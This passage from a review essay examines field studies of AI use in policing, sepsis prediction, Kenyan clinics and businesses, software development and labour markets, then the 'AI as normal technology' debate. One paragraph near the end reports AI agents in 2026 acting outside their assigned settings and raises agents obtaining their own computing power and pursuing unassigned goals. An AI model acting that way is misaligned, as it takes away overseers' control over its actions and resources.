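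*The Digital Leviathan* (Karlsson, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the IT University of Copenhagen, studies POL-INTEL, a platform that the American company Palantir built to combine and analyse data from the separate databases of Denmark's national police. The police advertised it as a "super weapon". Karlsson interviewed officers and other people involved, read internal handbooks and state reports, and traced how the data of people the police had profiled moved through the criminal justice system.

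Karlsson found that the promised effects and new working methods seldom fully materialised. Managers hoped that the platform would limit officers' discretion, which caused conflict within the force, but officers kept much of it. They still decided whom to stop, and racially biased decisions went into the platform as data. These findings contradict the idea that the computer now runs the police, whether it comes from enthusiasts or critics. Karlsson also argues that the platform's scientific image hides such decisions, and that the police influence the state that supposedly controls them. This last claim is much broader, and a study of one platform in one country can illustrate it but hardly prove it.

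Biased records can produce a feedback loop. Suppose that two districts have equal amounts of drug dealing, that residents report 40 cases a month in each district, and that a patrol discovers another 10 wherever it goes. If one extra report comes from the first district, the program sends the patrol there. The records then show about 50 cases in the first district and 40 in the second, so the program keeps the patrol in the first district, and the police can use the records to justify this.

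The loop is much weaker for crimes that victims report themselves. The Los Angeles trial was limited to burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which officers seldom discover by driving past. A patrol may also scare thieves away, so fewer crimes are recorded and the program sends the patrol elsewhere. Mohler and colleagues' model treats a street that is quiet because of the police like any other quiet street. Whether patrols lead to more patrols or fewer therefore depends on the crime and the place. A police officer Kaufmann interviewed found it hard to tell how arrests would affect the program's later forecasts.

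### Trials and audits

Mohler and colleagues tested their model against the police's own crime analysts. Every day, the program and an analyst each drew maps with twenty squares per twelve-hour shift, and a random draw decided which set the officers received. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew about the difference. The trial ran for 510 days in total across three Los Angeles divisions between 2011 and 2013. In separate tests of accuracy there and in Kent, the program's squares contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts'.

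Patrols that followed the program reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* reports this as 4.3 fewer crimes a week at average levels of patrol. On days when patrols followed the analysts' predictions, the effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

Mohler and colleagues describe the 7.4 per cent as the reduction associated with patrol time on the program's days. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, instead presents it as the difference between the program's patrols and the analysts'. The researchers randomized which map was used each day, but not how long officers patrolled. Officers went to the squares when they were free, and they are freer on days with little crime, so some of the association could come from low crime leading to more patrol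 time. The weaker result on the analysts' days makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol, the company that sold the software.

Other tests have been less favourable. In a randomised experiment in Philadelphia, property crime fell in the targeted areas, but these were so small and had so little property crime that the fall was not statistically significant. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 forecasts that PredPol, by then called Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The Markup counted only places that the police had not patrolled, so deterrence cannot explain the result. A police captain told The Markup that the department had hardly used the forecasts.

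The Los Angeles and Plainfield figures can both be correct. In the example above, the square with the recent burglary has a rate of 0.03 crimes a day, or about a 1.5 per cent chance of a crime during a twelve-hour shift. If an analyst's squares average half that rate, the program's predictions are right twice as often as the analyst's but still wrong about 98 times out of 100. Police chiefs who heard only that the program did better than analysts may have bought software they did not need.

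### Police software in 2025 and 2026

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but the ban does not cover maps that predict where crime will happen. In the same month, Amnesty International reported that at least 33 British police forces had used predictive systems, 32 to forecast crime by place and 11 to assess individuals. The British government has since announced plans for an AI-assisted crime map of England and Wales by 2030.

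Some police forces in the United States now also use language models to help write reports. Draft One, sold by the body-camera maker Axon, turns a camera's audio into a draft that the officer corrects and signs. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when AI helped to write a report and to keep the first draft. Researchers who looked only for crime maps would miss this software, even though it affects how police record crime and every later forecast depends on those records.

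### What one case can support

A single case can establish a mechanism, the steps by which one thing leads to another. Suchman's films show how a machine can confirm a mistake that it cannot detect. The same could happen with any device that registers only part of what its user does, including some developed since 1985.

One case can also refute a claim that allows no exceptions, and the choice of case then matters a great deal. Suchman regarded the copier as a test of the idea of action that its designers had built into it. The conditions favoured the designers, because copying has a clear goal and a fixed sequence of steps, and the machine enforced part of the order. If people don't simply follow the plan there, they are unlikely to do so in less structured settings. Denmark is a good place to test promises about police software for a similar reason. It is known as one of the world's most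 digitalised countries, so disappointing results there count for more than they would in a police force that still kept its files on paper.

A case can also suggest hypotheses about other places. Danish officers may have kept their discretion partly because they controlled what went into the database. Researchers could test this in a police force where software drafts the reports.

But one case shows very little about how common something is. Suppose a researcher picks a police force at random and finds that its officers ignore the map. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the researcher can conclude only that this happens in at least 5 per cent of forces. If officers in eleven randomly chosen forces all ignored the map, that minimum would rise to 76 per cent. In practice researchers rarely choose at random, because they need a force that will let them in, and more of them study software that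 has made the news.

A case is an equally poor basis for a forecast because the conditions that sustain a mechanism may change. One of Kaufmann's interviewees, an insider in the field, expected predictive policing to be standard procedure within ten years. The year after her chapter appeared, the Los Angeles police stopped using the program they had helped to test.

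## What studies of AI in hospitals, firms and labour markets have found

A study of one police force cannot show whether the same software would have a different effect elsewhere. Advocates of specificity expect that it would, and researchers can test this by comparing settings. Such comparisons are difficult because the task, the measure of success and the software may also differ between studies. In AI research, differences in software are the biggest problem. If programmers gained nothing from AI in 2025 and a great deal in 2026, their workplaces may explain the difference, or the second group may have had better models. The most useful studies therefore keep the model the same while the setting varies. Only a few do so, and the best of them concern sepsis.

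### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that uses those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

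Researchers usually grade sepsis prediction models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

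This looks like the portability trap, but Epic and the Michigan researchers had also measured different things. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he thought too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The Michigan team also excluded any score that came after a clinician had intervened, because the model used antibiotic orders as an input and a later score could simply reflect treatment that a doctor had already begun.

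Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, came much closer to isolating the effect of the setting. They studied 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and applied one clinical definition of sepsis to all. The hospitals had switched to a second version of Epic's model, but the first kept running without alerting anyone. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 in one health system to 0.84 in another. Because the model, task and measure were the same in all four systems, the difference must come largely from the hospitals and their patients.

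An earlier comparison suggests what the difference was. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a test of the first version on more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to recognise in people who are already very ill. The setting clearly mattered, but partly through patient characteristics that a hospital could look up in its own statistics before buying the software, whereas advocates of specificity tend to expect differences that only fieldwork would reveal.

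The second version achieved an AUC of between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first in every health system. The gap between the best and worst results shrank from 0.19 to 0.10. Each health system had tuned the new version on its own past patients before using it, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge how it would have done without this tuning. The gap may have shrunk because the model itself was better, which would suggest that local differences are a weakness of early models, or because engineers had fitted it to each setting.

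Hospitals still differed considerably after the tuning. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, whereas Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. The model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour unless the laboratory has already returned a blood count. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases for this reason, but only 10 per cent of Emory's. Which patients the software can help therefore depends partly on how quickly staff draw and analyse their blood.

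An alert does not mean the same thing everywhere either. Let $p$ be the share of patients who develop sepsis, $s$ the share of those patients whom the model flags, and $f$ the share of other patients whom it flags by mistake. The chance that an alert is right is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

At Oregon Health & Science University, 6.4 per cent of patients had sepsis, and the model wrongly flagged about 12 per cent of those who did not. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the figures were 1.8 per cent and about 4 per cent. With the model catching 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each hospital, roughly one alert in four was right in Oregon and one in five in Cleveland. The model was better at telling patients with and without sepsis apart in Cleveland, but its alerts were slightly more likely to be right in Oregon because sepsis was more common there. If sepsis had been as common in Cleveland as in Oregon,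 about half of Cleveland's alerts would have been right.

The choice of measure can produce differences almost as large as these. At Emory, the second version's AUC was 0.90 when the researchers counted each patient once, and 0.76 when they counted every score during the stay. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published results for Epic's first version ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. Part of that range probably comes from differences in the researchers' methods rather than between the hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that, within a single health system, another model's results varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

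Which setting a model performs better in can depend on the measure used. *Predictive model for daily risk alerts in sepsis patients in the ICU* tested a model on 417 patients at a hospital in its developers' own country and on a large American database. Its accuracy in predicting who would survive was higher at the hospital (82 per cent, compared with 77), but its AUC was higher on the American data (0.84, compared with 0.73). The accuracy figure overstates the model's performance at the hospital, because 350 of the patients there survived and a program that predicted survival for everybody would have been right 84 per cent of the time.

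Settings also differ within a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compares nine services in one hospital. The share of clinical variables with a statistically significant association with sepsis was 95 per cent in the emergency department but only 38 per cent in intensive care. Differences in patient numbers may explain some of that gap, since small samples yield fewer significant results. Scores based on fixed rules performed poorly where their variables were no longer informative, while machine-learning models maintained their performance better across services. This counts against a strong version of the claim that performance is specific to each setting, because a model that combines many variables can still work in some settings where a simple checklist fails.

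### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

An AUC measures whether a model could have warned somebody in time, but acting on the warning is up to the hospital's staff. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) studied how this worked at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina. A Duke team had built Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system for the emergency department. The system updated each patient's risk every hour, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review of such systems. On an average day of the pilot, 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and another 7 were at high risk.

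The hospital had its rapid response nurses watch the screen and call the emergency doctors about patients at risk. Doctors were not used to a nurse from another team telling them the likely diagnosis of a patient she had not examined, based on a program that could not show how it reached its result. The nurses had to find ways to make these calls useful and acceptable. Data & Society, which published the report, says they drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules, for example. PS News (2023) describes a two-year study in which the work included new training materials, new rules for communication and a good deal of workplace politics.

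Elish and Watkins call this repair work. In their view, a new system breaks existing arrangements, such as who may advise whom, and people have to mend them before the system does any good. A test of the model's predictions would not have shown the nurses' work. But an ethnography of one hospital cannot measure how much the repair contributed to patients' recovery. The system's developers also caution, in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, that lessons from a single centre may not transfer well.

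Sepsis Watch's predictions did transfer to another health system. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model on data from about 205,000 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, calls the model's performance across health systems strong and says such results are uncommon. The validation did not test whether Summa's nurses would have called the doctors or whether the doctors would have listened.

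### Clinics and small businesses in Kenya

A language model might depend less on its setting than a sepsis model does, because it can comment on almost anything a clinician writes, while a sepsis model calculates one number from a fixed list of inputs. The best evidence comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI Consult at Penda Health's chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. AI Consult, which was built on an OpenAI model, read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant that the clinician should reconsider something.

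The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where only some clinicians had the tool. In a sample of records reviewed by independent doctors, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI employees were among the researchers, which is a reason to repeat the study independently.

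In the early weeks of the project, clinicians who could see the red signals ended over a third of visits with a red unresolved, about the same share as colleagues who could not see them. Penda then appointed experienced colleagues to promote the tool and gave clinicians feedback on how they were using it. Their share fell to about a fifth. The clinics and the software were largely the same, so most of the improvement probably came from the way managers introduced the tool. This fits what Elish and Watkins saw at Duke, in a richer country and with a very different kind of AI.

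A second Kenyan experiment compared how different users fared with the same model. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small business owners an adviser based on GPT-4, which they could consult on WhatsApp. On average it made no difference to revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well gained at least 15 per cent, while those whose businesses had been struggling lost nearly 10 per cent. Both groups asked for advice about equally often. The struggling owners seem to have asked about harder problems, so the task may explain the result better than the setting does, although a struggling business also creates hard problems for its owner.

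If Otis and colleagues had reported only the average effect, readers would have concluded that AI advice has no effect on Kenyan businesses. When an effect differs between neighbours, a general description of "Kenya" hides that difference just as much as a description of "humanity" does.

### Programmers and the models they used

Programmers were among the first workers to use language models heavily, and several research groups have measured the results. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon curve. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to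 make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting and the experiment that might explain the slowdown, and found evidence that five contributed to it. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects had over a million lines of code and high quality standards. Becker and colleagues stressed that the result did not apply to programming in general, and that later models might speed up the same developers in the same setting.

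METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. For those ten, tasks now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI. The change from the first experiment is probably too large to be due to chance alone, and newer models are the obvious explanation, but METR called its data unreliable. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the true gain was probably larger than the measured one.

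The 47 new recruits had access to equally recent models but gained only about 4 per cent. Their projects were more varied and often younger, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that setting matters. The uncertainty ranges for both groups extend from a substantial gain to a 9 per cent loss.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on far more data from a single firm. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told his engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure he chose was the number of merged pull requests, which are packages of changes that colleagues check before adding them to the program. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and based its estimates on the 564 with enough active months. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold. After allowing for changes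 that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers attributed a 1.46-fold rise to AI. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though the researchers think these figures understate an effect that grows with use.

Comparing the company's newer and older code provides one of the best tests in software of whether AI's effects depend on the situation. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in repositories (stores of code) created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The difference between the two was statistically significant. Better models cannot easily explain this difference, because the company bought the same tools for both over the same months. The newer code was also in more modern programming languages, and He and colleagues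 cannot say whether age or language made the difference. Either way, the result makes METR's first finding less surprising, because the developers in that study were working in old and very large projects.

He and colleagues also tried but failed to separate the effect of better models from the effect of practice. Output rose after each of three model releases, but it rose just as much after a fictitious release they set in August 2025, when no new model came out.

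Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared generations of tools more directly. They studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, and matched each one who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. Newer tools therefore account for much of the difference between early and late studies, unless the people who adopted them would have done more work at that time anyway. Demirer and colleagues found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption.

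Two other studies differ on which software developers benefit from AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) used a trained program to detect AI-written code in more than 30 million commits. They estimate that AI had raised output by 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024, and that only experienced developers gained. Beginners nevertheless used AI more, in 37 per cent of their code compared with 27 per cent for experienced developers, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

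| Study | Design | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Randomised by task | 16 developers, 246 tasks | Tasks took 19% longer |
| METR | Randomised by task, with many tasks withheld | 57 developers, over 800 tasks | Tasks took 18% less time (returning) or 4% less (new) |
| He and colleagues | Each developer before and after adoption | 564 of 802 developers at one firm | 1.46 times as many pull requests |
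| Demirer and colleagues | Adopters matched with earlier users | Over 100,000 developers | 180% more commits, 30% more releases |
| *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* | Randomised by developer | 4,867 developers at three firms | 26% more completed tasks |
| Daniotti and colleagues | AI-written code detected by software | 160,097 developers | 3.6% more code contributions |

The disagreement about beginners could easily come from the setting. A junior employee gets tasks of a suitable size and a senior colleague who checks the result, whereas a beginner posting code in public may have neither. But the studies also used different measures, and developers at the company He and colleagues studied gained about equally at every rank below management. Nobody has yet given the same tool to similar beginners in both settings. The trials at the three companies used similar tools and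 their results varied, but each trial was too noisy to show whether the firms really differed.

Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI wrote 29 per cent of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, but roughly 20 per cent in India and 12 per cent in China. The leading American companies did not offer their models in China, which probably explains part of its lower share. Chinese programmers may also have put more of their work on Chinese websites, where the researchers would not have seen it.

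### From code to software that people use

The widest contrast in the table comes from a single study. According to Demirer and colleagues, developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but made 2.8 times as many commits, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases (the finished versions that users install). The people and tools were the same for every measure, so comparing one study that counts lines of code with another that counts releases would show a large difference even if the settings were the same.

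Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and launch it. How much this limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, which they estimate at 0.25. Nordhaus's forecasts also depended on the elasticity of substitution. If the two inputs have equal weight and human effort stays the same, doubling the supply of code raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26 per cent.

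Their figures for the next stage are lower still. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may need time to find them.

This kind of bottleneck is a general mechanism, and finding it among 100,000 developers is evidence that accounts of AI can generalise to some extent. But how narrow the bottleneck is depends partly on decisions in each workplace. The company that He and colleagues studied widened it by letting AI review more of its code. The share of pull requests reviewed by an AI program rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that this measure would miss many kinds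 of defect. A hospital or an aircraft manufacturer might not accept the same arrangement.

### Young workers and the adoption figures

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread loss of jobs in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. This is roughly the pattern national employment figures should show if the effects of AI differ between settings, with changes in some groups and little change in the total.

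The 19 per cent is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, for example, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen from 100 to about 89. In the November 2025 edition, which put the gap at 16 per cent, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. How people use AI therefore seems to matter as well as the technology, though customers may choose to automate the work that was already easiest to take over.

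Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this by controlling for shocks that hit a whole firm and finding the same pattern after excluding technology companies. But a firm short of money often stops hiring beginners before it dismisses anyone, and a control for the whole firm would not capture that. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released only on 30 November of that year, so any earlier decline must have had another cause.

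These studies also reveal little about particular workplaces. As Brookings explains, researchers combine employment records with a measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI or how much its workers use it. Two customer service centres count as equally exposed even if one has replaced its trainees with a chatbot and the other has banned chatbots.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use among 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than one or two per cent. Danish unions and employment law may explain why the effect was smaller than in the United States. But the Danish data ended in 2024, before AI agents became common, and hiring of beginners can fall without much change in the average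 for all workers. The American study did not find an economy-wide loss of jobs either, so the two results conflict less than a reader might expect from their titles.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on how the question is worded. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By the autumn of 2025 the share was about 10 per cent. The bureau then broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to between 17 and 18 per cent. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Combining the two series would therefore show a sudden acceleration at the end of 2025 that was caused by the change in wording.

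The survey is more useful for comparing industries that answered the same question in the same month. Throughout these years, firms in the information sector, such as publishers and software companies, were several times as likely as hotels and restaurants to report using AI, although both could buy the same models at the same price.

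## Whether particular cases can answer a general claim

A hotel and a software company that subscribe to the same AI model may use it differently, but when the developer changes the model, the change can reach both on the same day. When Kaufmann and Jeandesboz wrote, a police force and a hospital would have bought unrelated programs, so events in one had little bearing on the other. Anyone who follows their approach now has to explain why it still makes sense to study AI one setting at a time.

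### One model in thousands of settings

In Import AI's *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark lists some of AI's achievements, from passing a bar exam to finding unknown flaws in software. He observes that they all "stem from a common underlying technology", which developers keep improving. If so, the cases share a cause. A model that invents sources for a lawyer will probably invent them for a doctor too, and we can suspect this without studying how doctors use it.

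Advocates of specificity can reply that a shared cause need not have a shared effect. It helps to divide a result $y$, such as the percentage of cases a clinic diagnoses correctly, into three parts:

$$y = m + s + c$$

Here $m$ is what the model contributes everywhere, $s$ is what the setting contributes whichever model people use there, and $c$ is what the particular combination of model and setting contributes. Suppose an old model leads to 40 per cent correct diagnoses in one clinic and 60 per cent in another. If a new model raises these figures to 60 and 80, the clinics still differ but both gain 20 points, so a general account of what better models do would work well. If the figures become 70 and 55 instead, nobody could have predicted that from the model alone.

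The evidence so far supports both sides. Epic's second sepsis model beat the first in all four health systems where researchers compared them. But one GPT-4 adviser seems to have helped some Kenyan business owners and harmed others. Researchers could learn more by giving successive models to the same twenty workplaces. If each new model raised performance by about the same amount in all twenty, that would be strong evidence against the claim that a model's effects depend on the particular workplace.

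### Old studies of new machines

Field studies also take time, and the software may be gone before anyone reads about it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written in the summer of 2025, Scott Alexander and his colleagues cite a year-old survey of doctors and call it "already obsolete". Their group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an intelligence explosion begins within a few years. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it grows $2^6 = 64$-fold in two years, a short time for fieldwork, writing and peer review. Models that could do an hour's work when an ethnographer began such a study would be able to do more than a working week's by the time it was published.

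Measurements of performance do go out of date this quickly. But case studies also describe who may overrule whom, who bears the consequences of mistakes and what a manager counts as success, which change more slowly and are harder to foresee. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, predicted what AI would be like by 2026. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that he was "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he conceded. One forecast is not much evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor are his opponents in this debate. Still, it suggests that forecasters know least about AI's social effects, which field researchers study.

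This reply would fail if better models also eliminated the social arrangements. A nurse's skill in persuading doctors to act on an alert matters only as long as a doctor makes the decision. Researchers therefore need to repeat their studies in the same settings with newer models, as METR did with ten of the programmers it had studied earlier. Findings that still hold after several generations of software deserve more trust than findings that nobody has rechecked.

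### Effects that no single site contains

A study of any one place may miss some of a technology's largest effects. A study of a law firm might find that its lawyers draft motions twice as fast with AI. If the opposing firm has the same tool, both may file twice as many motions, and the judge has to read them all. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in law and scientific research, productivity gains tend to lead to such arms races without much benefit to society. Even many accurate studies of individual law firms could therefore mislead readers about the legal system as a whole.

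Disasters are an even harder problem. Suppose an AI system at any one site has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year. A team that watched 20 sites for five years would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing one, yet 200,000 such sites worldwide would have about two disasters a year.

The best answer to this objection is to choose sites where the separate parts come together. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi give a good example from the historian William Cronon in the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). In the nineteenth century, Chicago traders began to sort grain into broad grades so that distant buyers would not have to inspect it. Suppose the top grade allowed 4 per cent dirt. The owner of a grain warehouse, called an elevator, could buy one farmer's wheat with 1 per cent dirt, buy another's with 7 per cent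 for less, mix them equally and sell it all as top grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how, since each saw only his own sale. Studying one city's grain trade revealed a shift of power across the whole region.

Researchers can also study disasters through single organisations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and found that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage to its seals that they had once considered abnormal. Her findings can help other organisations notice the same habit in themselves. But Vaughan worked after the explosion, and no one could do such a study after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Economic growth can also be measured only with statistics for a whole economy. The objection from aggregation therefore succeeds against anyone who would use only case studies.

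In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside the settings people had assigned them to, which also casts doubt on Kaufmann's premise that people fix the parameters. Researchers can answer that they always had to discover the boundary of a situation. Actor-network theorists have argued since the 1980s that researchers should follow connections wherever they lead. People had also chosen the agents' tasks, tools and permissions. But the more freely a researcher redraws the boundary, the less the advice to study a particular situation means. That advice would be of little use for AI systems that obtained their own computing power and spent months pursuing goals nobody had given them.

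### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the singularity on general grounds. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal" even though both transformed society. They present their view as a description of AI today, a prediction and a recommendation about how to treat it. The economic part has four steps:

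1. AI affects society when people use it, not when a laboratory invents it.
2. Between invention and widespread use, companies have to build products, people have to decide to adopt them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each of these stages has its own speed limit.
3. Many of the limits are outside the software, so improving the software does not remove them.
4. The main economic effects will therefore take decades, even if AI methods improve suddenly.

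The first step is close to a truism, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their whole thesis almost tautological. But the step does exclude the possibility that a model could do serious harm while its makers are still testing it. The incidents of 2026 suggest that this possibility should be taken seriously.

The second step has more supporting evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as setting insurance premiums or assessing the risk of child abuse. Most of these used simple statistical methods that were decades old. They attribute much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will fail.

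Habits and buildings cause delays too. The economic historian Paul David found that the productivity gains from electricity took about forty years to appear in the statistics after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rearranged the whole factory around production lines. Workers also needed more autonomy, which changed how firms hired and trained them.

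A similar gap between having a technology and relying on it appeared in the early figures for generative AI. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used it, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours at each end of the range, which implies that an hour with AI produced about 25 per cent more. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40 per cent of their working time to raise national productivity by 10 per cent. Use has grown since 2024, and the gain per hour probably has too, so the calculation can show what has to change but can't be used to predict how long that will take.

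Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a model can do from what it can do reliably. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, while self-driving cars took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that the two and other researchers have since proposed measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. Suppose two agents each get 90 per cent of travel bookings right. If one always fails on trips with more than three stops, a travel agency can give those trips to its staff, but if the other fails at random, somebody has to check every booking and the agency may save nothing.

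The third step matters most for the singularity. An AI system that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for drug trials, court rulings and customers. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor do not think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves such self-improvement. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it. That claim is harder to defend now that Anthropic says Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research.

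Some readers doubt that "normal" is the right word. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan imagined company heads leaving most of their big decisions to AI. Such an AI would be at least close to AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because by "normal" they mean a technology that spreads gradually and stays under human control, however capable it is, but this makes the word more reassuring than their theory.

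They deserve credit for making predictions that could fail. They expect that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Some evidence already challenges the second prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity is not clearly against the donor's interests, so this does not refute the prediction. A better test of their main claim would be whether hospitals, courts or air traffic controllers hand over whole decisions to a new kind of model within two or three years of its release. If several such institutions did so in many countries, the comparison with electricity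 would fail.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

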